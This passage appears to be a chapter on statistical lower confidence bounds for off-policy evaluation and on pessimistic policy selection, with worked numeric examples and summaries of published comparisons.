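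*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduces the zoom correction to avoid this waste. The correction adapts to the amount of selection bias, so it widens the interval less when one candidate is clearly ahead than when many are close. It allows any dependence between the candidates' errors, which suits estimates from a shared log, and it does not require a parametric model of the data. It also extends to the top $k$ candidates. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a controlled amount of randomness to the selection. It reports shorter intervals than existing methods, but the selected candidates may differ slightly from the plain top-$k$ list. The best correction depends on its purpose, since *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best method for estimating a winner's value can differ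 from the best method for keeping regret low.

These corrections assume that each candidate's estimate was unbiased before the selection. Bastani and colleagues point out that this holds when a firm compares a few fixed options in a randomised experiment, but fails when a fitted model predicts who would benefit from what. Importance sampling estimates are unbiased if the behaviour probabilities are correct and the candidates were trained on other data. An interval also needs a trustworthy standard error. In the ten-episode log, the better policy's weighted returns are all zero in 90% of cases. The estimated standard error is then zero too, so multiplying it by 1.96 or by 3.7 gives an interval containing only 0, although the policy's value is 1.

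## Lower confidence bounds on a policy's value

A lower confidence bound should lie below the policy's value for nearly all logs, including unlucky ones that contain no large weights. Methods for constructing one differ in their assumptions and in how much data they need before the bound is high enough to be useful.

### What the 95% refers to

Choose a policy $\pi$ before looking at the log $D$, and choose an error probability $\delta$, usually 0.05. A one-sided lower confidence bound is a number $L(D)$, computed from the log, that satisfies

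$$\Pr_D\left[L(D) \le J(\pi)\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The policy's value $J(\pi)$ is fixed while the log is random, so if the service collected its log many times and computed the bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would lie below $J(\pi)$. The bound from one particular log is either below $J(\pi)$ or above it, and claiming that $J(\pi)$ exceeds that bound with probability 95% would require a prior distribution. The 95% guarantee does not limit how far the remaining bounds can exceed $J(\pi)$.

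The bound applies only to the average return. In the running example, policy B's estimated value is 11.5 hours with a standard error of 0.3, so if the errors are normally distributed, its 95% lower bound is $11.5 - 1.645 \times 0.3 = 11.0$ hours. Even so, one subscriber in five would watch only 1.5 hours a month under B. Quantiles of returns measure this risk.

A valid bound may not be useful. For example, viewing time cannot be negative, so 0 is a valid lower bound for every policy. A useful bound is also tight, meaning that it is usually only a little below the true value.

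The policy must be fixed in advance because every further policy tested on the same data brings another chance of error. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh therefore use a fifth of the episodes to find one promising policy and the rest to test it once in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). They also describe a version that repeats this procedure as new data arrive. They stated that the probability of an error over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$, but Thomas corrected this bound to $k\delta$ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (2017).

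### Four standard constructions

Let $G_i$ be the return of logged episode $i$ and $X_i = w^{(i)}_{0:T-1}G_i$ its weighted return. If the behaviour probabilities are correct and coverage is complete, the $X_i$ are independent and each has mean $J(\pi)$, so we can bound $J(\pi)$ by bounding the mean of the $X_i$ from a sample. Let $\bar X$ be the sample average and $s$ the sample standard deviation, and suppose every $X_i$ must lie between 0 and $b$.

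Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range:

$$L = \bar X - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample's spread:

$$L = \bar X - s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Both bounds hold for logs of any size and for any distribution within the range. The Bernstein bound divides $b$ by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, so a wide range loosens it less when the log is large.

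Student's $t$ drops the range altogether:

$$L = \bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where the multiplier is about 1.65 for a large log. This assumes that $\bar X$ is normally distributed, which the central limit theorem makes nearly true once the log is large enough. How large depends on the weights.

The bootstrap simulates collecting new logs by drawing $n$ episodes from the existing log with replacement. It recomputes the estimate on each resample and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The percentile version sorts the results and takes the one at position $\delta \times 2000$ as the lower bound, which is the 100th smallest when $\delta = 0.05$. The BCa refinement shifts that position to correct for bias and skewness. The bootstrap works with any estimator that can be recomputed, including self-normalised, doubly robust and fitted ones, but it assumes that the log resembles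 the population it came from.

Thomas and colleagues call a method safe if its guarantee requires only that the environment is correctly described and does not change, and semi-safe if it also relies on an assumption that is false but reasonable. Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds are safe, while the $t$ and bootstrap bounds are semi-safe. When applied to weighted returns, all four methods require the probability of every logged action. The Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds also require $b$, which depends on the smallest probability that the behaviour policy could give to any action the candidate might take. If each evening's ratio can reach 2, the weight for a month of thirty evenings can exceed a billion.

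### A worked example

In the earlier example, a service shows one of two titles on a single evening. The candidate always shows the new title, and its value is 0.8 hours. We assume that nobody can watch for more than an hour and, for simplicity, that every viewing of the new title lasts exactly 0.8 hours. If the behaviour policy showed the new title 1% of the time, a typical log of 1,000 evenings has ten with weight 100 and $X_i = 80$, and 990 with $X_i = 0$. Then $\bar X = 0.8$, $s = 7.96$ and $b = 100$.

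Hoeffding's bound subtracts $100\sqrt{\ln 20/2000} = 3.87$ hours from the estimate. The Bernstein bound subtracts 0.68 for the spread and 0.86 for the range, and the $t$ bound subtracts 0.41. The table compares these results with those from a log in which the behaviour policy was a fair coin toss, so 500 evenings have weight 2.

| 95% lower bound (true value 0.8) | New title shown 50% of the time | New title shown 1% of the time |
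|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.72 | −3.07 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.71 | −0.75 |
| Student's $t$ | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.76 | 0.40 |

The choice of method hardly matters with the coin-toss log, but with the other log the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds are below zero and therefore useless. With the same estimate and the same 1% policy, the Bernstein bound would reach 0.4, the value of the familiar title, after about 6,500 evenings, and the Hoeffding bound after about 94,000.

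The $t$ and bootstrap bounds are much higher because they use only the spread observed in the log. This is harmless here because the $t$ bound exceeds 0.8 only if 17 or more evenings showed the new title, which happens in fewer than 3% of logs. When returns cannot be negative, the absence of large weights from the log lowers both the estimate and the bound.

A lower bound can be far too high when the episodes missing from the log are bad ones. Suppose that the new title makes subscribers cancel, which the service counts as −1 hour, and that the candidate shows each title half the time. The candidate's value is $0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.5 \times 1 = -0.3$. The behaviour policy has a 37% chance of never showing the new title in a log of 100 evenings. Every evening then has the same weighted reward, about 0.2, so the spread is zero and both methods put the lower bound at 0.2. Their nominal 95% bounds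 therefore hold at most 63% of the time. If we add an hour to every reward beforehand, so that none is negative, and subtract it from the bound afterwards, the bound in those same logs is −0.29, which is too high by less than 0.01.

### Truncating the weights

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, found a way to keep a guarantee without paying for the largest possible weight. They rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and replace each $X_i$ by $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$ for some threshold $c$. Capping can only lower an average, so $\mathbb{E}[Y_i] \le J(\pi)$, and any lower bound on the mean of the capped values is also a lower bound on the policy's value. The Bernstein inequality then applies with $c$ in place of $b$:

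$$L = \bar Y - s_Y\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Capping biases the estimate downward. If the threshold is too low, the average drops too much, and if it is too high, the penalty for a wide range returns. The threshold must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it on a twentieth of the episodes and compute the bound on the rest.

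They tested this on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard control problem in which a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill. The log had 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps, with an average weighted return of 0.191. The largest weighted return in the log was about 316, while the largest possible one was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 and the Bernstein inequality gave −129,703. The truncated version, with the best threshold near 100, gave 0.154. Anderson's inequality gave 0.055. This older method uses the whole observed distribution and depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, and it requires every episode to come from the same behaviour policy.

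Truncation helps when a few very large values account for most of the range but little of the average. In the video log with ten weights of 100, all the information is in those ten evenings, so halving the cap to 40 halves the average along with the penalties, and the bound stays below zero. Even with truncation, importance sampling bounds can require more data than is available in fields such as robotics. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) makes this point in arguing for approximate bounds from the bootstrap.

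### The Efron-Stein bound for self-normalised weights

A self-normalised estimate always stays within the range of the observed rewards. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, turn this into a bound for one-step decisions. Let $W_k$ be the weight of logged decision $k$, $Z$ the sum of all the weights and $x = \ln(2/\delta)$, which is 3.69 for a 95% bound. A subscript plus sign means that a negative number becomes zero. Their bound is

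$$L = \left(B\left(\hat J_{\text{SN}} - \varepsilon\right)_+ - \sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}}\right)_+.$$

The three corrections, $\varepsilon$, $B$ and the final square root, deal with separate sources of error.

The term $\varepsilon$ covers chance in the logged actions. Imagine redrawing the action in decision $k$ from the behaviour policy, which changes its weight to $W'_k$ and the total to $Z^{(k)}$. The estimate can move by at most $d_k = W_k/Z + W'_k/Z^{(k)}$. The Efron-Stein approach adds up the squares of these possible movements:

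$$V = \mathbb{E}[d_1^2] + \dots + \mathbb{E}[d_n^2], \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{2(V+U)\left(x + \tfrac12\ln\left(1+\tfrac{V}{U}\right)\right)}.$$

The expectation of $d_k^2$ holds the logged situations and the first $k$ weights fixed and averages over the rest. $U$ is the average of $V$ over all actions that the behaviour policy might have taken in those situations. $V$ is small when no single decision accounts for much of the total weight.

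The factor $B$ accounts for the bias that self-normalising introduces. It is the smaller of 1 and $1/\mathbb{E}[n/\min_k (Z - W_k)]$, so it stays near 1 if the total weight is reliably close to $n$ and falls if the total might be much smaller. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and allows for random variation in which situations the log contains.

The bound requires more knowledge of the behaviour policy than truncation does, although it does not require a largest weight. The calculation simulates new actions, so the analyst must be able to compute the probability of every action in every logged situation, and a record of the probabilities of the chosen actions is not enough. The theorem also assumes that exactly one action in each situation earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, as when the action is a guess at a label, so it does not apply to rewards such as viewing hours.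 Kuzborskij and colleagues found a mistake in their original treatment of the bias, and the formula above is the corrected version.

The bound is useful only if the weights are not too concentrated. $V$ is related to the effective sample size $1/\sum_k (W_k/Z)^2$, which is roughly the number of decisions made under the candidate policy that would be as informative as the log. The video log with ten large weights has an effective sample size of 10. Even if its rewards satisfied the theorem's assumptions, $\varepsilon$ would exceed 1 and the bound would be zero.

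### Logarithmic smoothing

*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hard cap with a gradual one. It substitutes $\ln(1+\lambda X_i)/\lambda$ for each $X_i$, where $\lambda$ is a positive number fixed beforehand. With $\lambda = 0.032$, a weighted reward of 1 hardly changes, while one of 80 shrinks to about 40. A larger $\lambda$ increases bias and reduces variance.

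A short argument gives the bound. The $X_i$ are independent with mean $J(\pi)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^n (1+\lambda X_i)\right] = \left(1+\lambda J(\pi)\right)^n.$$

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the product is therefore less than $(1+\lambda J(\pi))^n/\delta$. Taking logarithms and solving for $J(\pi)$ gives

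$$L = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\exp\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln(1+\lambda X_i) - \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right) - 1\right].$$

Sakhi and colleagues derive the same formula, for costs instead of rewards, from a family of bounds that use more and more moments of the weighted rewards. If the bound uses only the first two moments, it is best to clip large values at $1/\lambda$. Using all the moments leads to the logarithm, and they prove that the resulting bound is never looser than the clipped one.

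The analyst needs non-negative rewards and the probabilities of the logged actions, but does not need an upper limit on the weights. Sakhi and colleagues state the result for one-step decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, but the argument above also covers whole episodes if each episode's weighted return is treated as one observation. It does not cover doubly robust estimates, because their terms can be negative.

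With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt n$, the value they use in their evaluation experiments, the bound is 0.69 for the video service's coin-toss log and 0.31 for the other log. The 0.31 is lower than the 0.39 and 0.40 from the $t$ and bootstrap methods, but it comes with a guarantee, and the Hoeffding and Bernstein methods gave no useful bound for that log. The results depend on $\lambda$, and setting it to 0.1 changes the bounds to 0.74 and 0.19. If the service tries several values and keeps the highest bound, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

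### Betting against a claimed value

Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, remove that choice by treating the bound as a gambling problem. To test whether the policy's value could be as low as $\nu$, a gambler starts with one unit of money. Before each logged decision the gambler stakes a fraction $\beta$ of the current wealth, which comes back multiplied by $X_i/\nu$, and keeps the rest in cash. The wealth after the whole log is

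$$M_n(\nu) = \prod_{i=1}^n\left(1-\beta+\beta\,\frac{X_i}{\nu}\right).$$

If $\nu$ is the true value, each bet breaks even on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Taking $\delta = 0.05$, we can reject $\nu$ at the 95% level if the wealth reaches 20. Lower values of $\nu$ make the bets pay more, and the lower confidence bound is the smallest $\nu$ at which the wealth does not reach 20.

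Any fixed fraction gives a valid bound. Setting the fraction to $\beta = \lambda\nu/(1+\lambda\nu)$ makes the gambler's wealth equal the product from logarithmic smoothing, so choosing $\lambda$ means choosing how much to bet. Ryu and colleagues use Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, which divides the starting money among all fractions between 0 and 1 and lets each share grow or shrink separately. The total is at least the wealth from the best single fraction in hindsight, divided by $\sqrt{\pi(n+1)}$, where $\pi$ is the mathematical constant.

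This bound requires the same information as logarithmic smoothing and has nothing to tune. For large logs, its distance from the true value depends on the variance of the weighted rewards, whereas earlier guarantees depended on their average square, which is larger. For the video service, it gives 0.72 with the coin-toss log and 0.20 with the other, compared with 0.69 and 0.31 for logarithmic smoothing. With the coin-toss log, the variance is half the average square, so this bound can improve on logarithmic smoothing. With the other log, where large weights are rare, the variance and average square are almost equal (63.4 and 64), and dividing by $\sqrt{\pi(n+1)}$, about 56 here, loosens the bound considerably because only ten evenings are informative.

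The results of published comparisons also depend on the problem. Sakhi and colleagues compared the methods on the kropt classification dataset, measuring what share of the policy's true value each bound guaranteed. With 256 logged decisions, the Efron-Stein bound guaranteed 0%, a Bernstein bound on clipped weights 8%, and logarithmic smoothing 64%. With 16,384 decisions, the figures were 74%, 86% and 96%. Kuzborskij and colleagues had found their Efron-Stein bound tighter than a Bernstein bound on smoothed weights, on an artificial problem with 10,000 decisions and error probabilities of up to 10%.

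### Measured coverage

The true value is known in a simulation, so researchers can count how often a lower bound exceeds it. Thomas and colleagues drew between 20 and 2,000 values from a skewed gamma distribution, computed 95% lower bounds on its mean, and repeated this 100,000 times. The truncated bound was never too high. The error rate of the $t$ bound started below 5% and rose toward 5% as the samples grew, while that of the BCa bootstrap stayed around 5%. These results offer only limited reassurance about the bootstrap because the test was mild. The largest of 2,000 draws from that distribution is typically about five times the mean, while the largest weighted return in the mountain car log was more than 1,600 times the average.

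Kuzborskij and colleagues generated 100 logs of 10,000 decisions, with an effective sample size of 655. The Efron-Stein bound and three others with finite-sample guarantees lay below the true value in all 100 logs, whatever the nominal error probability, so all of them were looser than necessary. Empirical likelihood, whose guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data, gave bounds very close to the true value on average, but they varied so much from log to log that coverage fell below the nominal level when the error probability was small.

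Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, tested percentile bootstrap bounds in more realistic conditions. They trained policies on mountain car data with three learning algorithms and estimated the behaviour probabilities from the log. After each of ten rounds of training, they computed 95% lower bounds using a few hundred fresh episodes. The bounds exceeded the true value in at most 5% of the 40 repetitions, except in two cases where the rate was slightly higher, one with self-normalised importance sampling and one with a self-normalised doubly robust estimator.

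Forty repetitions are too few to determine the error rate in any single case, since a bound with a true error rate of 10% would still pass this check about 22% of the time. But if every true rate had been 5%, about a third of the cases would have failed by chance. Only two did, which suggests that the bounds were mostly too low.

Some of the lower bounds were far too low. For policies trained with double DQN, one of the algorithms, the average gap between the bound and the policy's true value was 49 points of return for importance sampling, 8 for a learned model of the environment and 6 for the doubly robust estimator. The last two bounds showed that the learned policies had outperformed the behaviour policy, but the importance sampling bound never did. The learned model's prediction task was easy because it involved only the car's next position and speed, which determine the reward and when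 the episode ends.

### Errors outside the bound

A confidence bound accounts for random variation in the logged data, but is calculated as if the rest of the analysis were correct. Kiyohara and colleagues write their interval formulas as bounds on the difference between an estimate and its expected value, $\mathbb{E}_D[\hat J(\pi)]$, which equals $J(\pi)$ only if the estimator is unbiased.

Fitted value functions often converge to the wrong value as the log grows. In the dosing example of Bastani and colleagues, every resampled log would produce nearly the same misleading line, so a bootstrap bound would settle just below the false prediction. Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge that learned models of the environment can have the same problem.

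Hidden confounding biases importance-weighted estimates in the same way. Sequential exchangeability, an assumption Rawat lists, rules it out by requiring the recorded history to capture whatever influenced both the choice of action and the later outcomes. Suppose half of the subscribers are fans who watch the new title for 1.2 hours, while the others watch it for 0.4. An editor who knows who the fans are showed it to 90% of them and 10% of the others, but the log doesn't record who is a fan. The new title was shown on half of all evenings, so the analyst gives each of those evenings weight 2. The estimate for always showing it is then $2 \times (0.45 \times 1.2 + 0.05 \times 0.4) = 1.12$ hours, but the true value is 0.8. With enough data, a 95% lower bound would rise above 0.8 and stay there.

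Poor coverage is less harmful if the bound uses ordinary importance sampling and non-negative returns. Thomas and colleagues show that their bound remains valid when the candidate takes actions that the behaviour policy never took. Those actions contribute nothing to the estimate, which is therefore too low on average. The service may then reject a good policy, but the bound still exceeds the true value in no more than 5% of logs. A fitted model doesn't have this guarantee, because its predictions for those actions may be too high.

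Finally, the guarantee assumes that subscribers, titles and competing services will behave after deployment as they did while the log was collected. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* notes that firms often retrain advertising policies every day because this assumption fails. In such settings even the safe bounds are only approximate, and the $t$ method's assumption that the average is normally distributed may cause less error than the assumption that behavior stays the same.

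## Choosing the policy with the best lower bound

A service that has computed a lower confidence bound $L(\pi)$ for every candidate can deploy the policy with the highest bound:

$$\hat\pi_L = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} L(\pi).$$

Researchers call this rule pessimism because it treats each policy's value as if it were near the bottom of its plausible range. In the running example, if the errors are normally distributed, each policy's 95% lower bound is its estimate minus 1.645 standard errors. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimate gives a 95% upper bound.

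| Policy | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.71 | 12.0 | 15.29 |
| B | 11.01 | 11.5 | 11.99 |
| C | 10.72 | 10.8 | 10.88 |

Ranking by lower bound selects B instead of A, which drops to last place with a bound below the baseline's 10 hours. The exact confidence level matters little here, since B has the highest bound at every level between about 62% and 99.7%. At lower levels A still ranks first because the penalty is too small, and at higher levels C ranks first because its estimate is so precise.

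### What the rule guarantees

Suppose that every estimate lies within some width $w(\pi)$ of the truth, so that $|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le w(\pi)$, and let $L(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - w(\pi)$. If $\pi^*$ is the best candidate, the regret of the lower-bound choice satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_L) &\le J(\pi^*) - L(\hat\pi_L) && \text{(a policy's bound lies below its value)}\\
&\le J(\pi^*) - L(\pi^*) && \text{(}\hat\pi_L\text{ has the highest bound)}\\
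&= J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*) + w(\pi^*) && \text{(definition of } L\text{)}\\
&\le 2w(\pi^*) && \text{(the estimate is within } w(\pi^*) \text{ of the truth).}
\end{aligned}$$

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this argument in a footnote to *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and describe it as folklore. The same steps work with any other candidate in place of $\pi^*$, so the chosen policy is worth at least $J(\pi) - 2w(\pi)$ for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$. If one good candidate has a precise estimate, the chosen policy is therefore nearly as good as that candidate, or better, however many noisy candidates are on the list.

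Choosing the highest estimate gives a weaker result. Since $\hat J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi^*)$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \left[\hat J(\pi^*) + w(\pi^*)\right] - \left[\hat J(\hat\pi) - w(\hat\pi)\right] \le w(\pi^*) + w(\hat\pi).$$

The limit on the loss now also depends on the chosen policy's width, and the policy with the highest estimate often has a large width. If B is the best policy in the running example, the lower-bound rule loses at most 0.99 hours, while the highest-estimate rule, which picks A, loses at most $0.49 + 3.29 = 3.78$ hours.

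The intervals in the table give sharper limits for this log. Deploying B can lose at most $15.29 - 11.01 = 4.28$ hours, which happens if A is at the top of its range, while deploying A can lose at most $11.99 - 8.71 = 3.28$ hours. The lower-bound rule secures the highest guaranteed value but not the smallest worst-case regret, so a service that cared most about limiting its regret would pick A.

### Bounds that hold for every candidate at once

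The service might pick any candidate, so the argument works only if all the lower bounds hold at once. Separate 95% bounds do not ensure this. Suppose that 100 candidates have the same true value and independent errors. The selected candidate has the highest bound, so its bound exceeds the true value whenever at least one of the 100 bounds does. This happens with probability $1 - 0.95^{100} = 0.994$.

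The usual remedy is the union bound, also known as the Bonferroni correction. The probability that at least one of $m$ bounds fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, so computing each bound with error probability $\delta/m$ keeps the total at or below $\delta$. The regret guarantee also requires that the estimate of $\pi^*$ not be too low, which adds one more event, so $m+1$ replaces $m$ there. With normal errors, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.645 to 2.13 for three candidates, 3.29 for 100 and about 3.5 for 256. In Hoeffding's bound, $\ln(m/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$, which increases the width by 59% for 100 candidates and 82% for 1,000. Kuzborskij and colleagues make the equivalent change to their Efron-Stein bound by adding $\ln m$ to $x$.

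The extra width is modest, but it can change the choice because a larger multiplier penalises noisy estimates more. With three candidates, the corrected bounds are 7.74 for A, 10.86 for B and 10.69 for C, so B still ranks first. With 20 candidates, the multiplier passes 2.8 and C overtakes B. Adding 17 poor policies to the list would therefore lead the service to choose a policy whose estimated value is 0.7 hours lower, even though the evidence about B and C is unchanged. The service can avoid this by ranking with a fixed multiplier and correcting only the bound it reports for the winner. The reported bound is still valid, but the regret guarantee becomes weaker. The union bound also overcorrects when the candidates' errors are strongly correlated.

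Simultaneous bounds can also show which candidates could still be the best. *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces* (2026) applied a Bonferroni correction to 19 policies and eliminated the 17 whose upper bounds were below the leader's lower bound. The two that remained were the leader, with a certified improvement of at least 40.71%, and one rival, with a lower bound of 28.57%.

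*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses such bounds to decide how many answers a language model should generate before a scoring model picks one. One rule it considers chooses the number with the highest estimated value. The other chooses the number with the largest lower bound on the improvement over a single answer, or a single answer if no bound is positive. Both rules reach the best value among the candidate numbers as the log grows, but only the lower-bound rule also has a guarantee against doing worse than a single answer.

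### When the log barely covers the best policy

A limit of $2w(\pi^*)$ is useful only if the log contains good evidence about the best policy. If A is the best policy in the running example, the limit is 6.6 hours.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) analyses the lower-bound rule for one-step decisions, assuming that the behaviour policy takes the best action at least a fraction $1/C^*$ of the time. It proves that when $C^* \ge 2$, no rule can improve on the lower-bound rule's worst-case regret by more than a logarithmic factor.

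Choosing the highest estimate has no such protection. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it can fail even when the behaviour policy nearly always takes the best action, and that a larger log need not help. Suppose the familiar title is worth 0.4 hours an evening and the log, however long, contains exactly one showing of another title. A fifth of subscribers would watch the other title for an hour and the rest would not watch it, so it is worth 0.2 hours. In one log out of five, the subscriber shown the other title watches it for an hour, and the service switches to the worse title. A lower bound based on one showing would be far below 0.4, so the lower-bound rule keeps the familiar title.

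The lower-bound rule does badly when the rarely logged action is the good one. In Doroudi and colleagues' rare-action example, ranking by Student's $t$ lower bounds would identify the better policy in about 1 in 9,000 ten-episode logs, compared with 1 in 10 for choosing the highest estimate. One or two large weights raise the estimate but widen the confidence interval even more, so the lower bound falls. To choose correctly at least half the time, the lower-bound rule needs more than 1,000 episodes, while choosing the highest estimate needs 69. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) uses a similar case to prove how large the rule's regret can be. In that case, the best action has the fewest observations and every other action always earns the same reward.

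The widths must also be accurate. The rule favours estimates with small standard errors, so an estimator that understates its error moves a candidate up the ranking. If a fitted model estimated C's value at 11.8, an hour too high, with the same standard error of 0.05, C would rank first with a lower bound of 11.72, which is above its true value of 10.8.

### Pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules

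How often a log covers the best option well determines how much the lower-bound rule helps. Xiao and colleagues studied this for a one-step choice among $k$ actions. The log contains $n_i$ rewards for action $i$, with average $\hat\mu_i$, and a rule picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ gives the lower-bound rule. An $\alpha$ of zero gives the greedy rule, which picks the highest average, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule, which picks the highest upper bound. Optimism makes sense, even with no further data to learn from, if all the well-tested actions are poor and an untested one might be better.

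In the worst case, none of these rules is much better than the others. No rule can guarantee a regret below some constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of observations of the least-logged action, because the data cannot show whether that action is the best one and any rule may choose wrongly. Every $\alpha$ within the usual confidence range gives a guarantee within a logarithmic factor of the best possible one.

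The rules differ on particular problems. With the actions numbered from best to worst, let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the values of the best action and action $i$, and let $u_i = \sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)/n_i}$ be the confidence width. The upper bounds on regret, omitting a small additive term $\delta$, are as follows.

| Rule | Limit on regret | Evidence needed for a small limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | $\min_i\,(\Delta_i + 2u_i)$ | Plenty of data on one good action |
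| Greedy | $\min_i\,(\Delta_i + u_i + \max_{j>i} u_j)$ | Plenty of data on one good action and on every worse action |
| Upper bound | $\min_i\,(\Delta_i + 2\max_{j>i} u_j)$ | Plenty of data on every action worse than some good one |

Simulations with 100 actions agreed with these limits. The lower-bound rule did best when the behaviour policy took the best or tenth-best action often and the rest occasionally. Optimism did best when the behaviour policy rarely took the best action, or any of the best ten, and spread its choices evenly over the others.

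Xiao and colleagues argue that logs that favour optimism are uncommon. If chance determines which $m$ of the $k$ actions the log covers well, the lower-bound rule has a smaller upper limit on regret than the optimistic rule with probability at least $1 - m!(k-m)!/k!$. That minimum is 50% for two actions, but 99.6% for ten actions if the log covers five well. In simulations of actual regret, the share of problems on which the lower-bound rule did best also approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

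This argument assumes that coverage is unrelated to quality. A competent behaviour policy takes good actions more often, which strengthens the case for the lower-bound rule. The case is weaker when a promising new treatment or product is one that the behaviour policy seldom tried.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable regret on every problem. The lower-bound rule has an advantage when regret is compared with the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. Its regret is at most that difficulty times a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the size of the log, and neither of the other rules has this property. This criterion requires low regret only where the best action is easy to evaluate, so whether to adopt it depends on which problems one cares about.

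### Selection experiments

Kuzborskij and colleagues compared selection scores on classification problems, where choosing the correct label earns 1 and any other label earns 0. The behaviour policy tended to choose the wrong label for two of the classes. One of the three candidate policies strongly favoured the correct label, and the other two were trained to maximise an importance sampling or self-normalised estimate. The table shows the chosen policy's average reward on separate test data over ten trials. The last column gives the average of the published results for eight real datasets of 1,484 to 28,056 examples each.

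| Score used for selection | 5,000 artificial decisions | 10,000 | 20,000 | Real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efron-Stein lower bound | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Bernstein lower bound on smoothed weights | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Empirical likelihood lower bound | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

Kuzborskij and colleagues conclude that selection must use a confidence-based score. Results on the real datasets support this for the Efron-Stein and Bernstein bounds, but on the artificial data the doubly robust estimate did better than the Bernstein bound at all three log sizes. The empirical likelihood bound, which did not reach its nominal coverage at small error probabilities, did worst on the real data.

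Other bounds were often too loose to select a policy. One based on Chebyshev's inequality gave no usable answer on seven of the eight real datasets, and a doubly robust lower bound gave none on three. The error probability was 0.01, split evenly among the three candidates, but the researchers raised it to 0.05 on two datasets where every bound was otherwise useless. A good bound helps in these tests, but a loose or unreliable one can be worse than a plain estimate. The design also favours lower bounds, because two of the three candidates were trained in a way that raised their own estimates.

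*Pessimistic Model Selection for Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2021) applies the rule to decisions over many steps. The method divides the log into 20 parts. It trains a candidate on the first part and evaluates the resulting policy on the second, then trains on the first two and evaluates on the third, and so on. It averages these doubly robust estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones, to get the candidate's overall estimate and standard error. It then picks the candidate with the highest lower confidence limit and retrains it on the whole log.

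The experiments used six simulated environments and five learning algorithms, with 70 candidate policies per algorithm. The top 10% of candidates ranked by lower bound had much lower average regret than the full set. In a separate comparison of 70 policies on a navigation task, this rule picked the best policy, while choosing the highest estimate from self-normalised importance sampling, a learned model of the environment or fitted Q evaluation did not. The alternatives differed from the new method in both estimator and selection rule, so the comparison does not show how much the lower bound contributed.

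The theoretical guarantee is weak at the settings Yang and colleagues used. It limits regret to two widths with probability at least $1 - m\alpha$ in large samples, where $m$ is the number of candidates and $\alpha$ is the error probability for each. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and 70 candidates, the guaranteed probability is only 30%. A 95% guarantee would need $\alpha = 0.0007$, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from 2.6 to 3.4. The proof also assumes that every candidate's value converges to that of the optimal policy as the log grows, so the choice between them eventually stops mattering. They acknowledge that this assumption may be too strong and propose two refinements that relax it, both of which performed about as well as the original.

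Ryu and colleagues tested their betting bound against logarithmic smoothing and the empirical Bernstein bound. They trained 48 candidate policies, using six learning methods with eight settings each, on three datasets at three log sizes, and repeated every test 50 times. The betting bound's choices had the highest average improvement in five of the nine combinations of dataset and log size, and were statistically indistinguishable from the best in the other four. With 1% of the PenDigits data, its choices improved on a policy trained with plain importance sampling by 44%, compared with 41% for the Bernstein bound and 35% for logarithmic smoothing.

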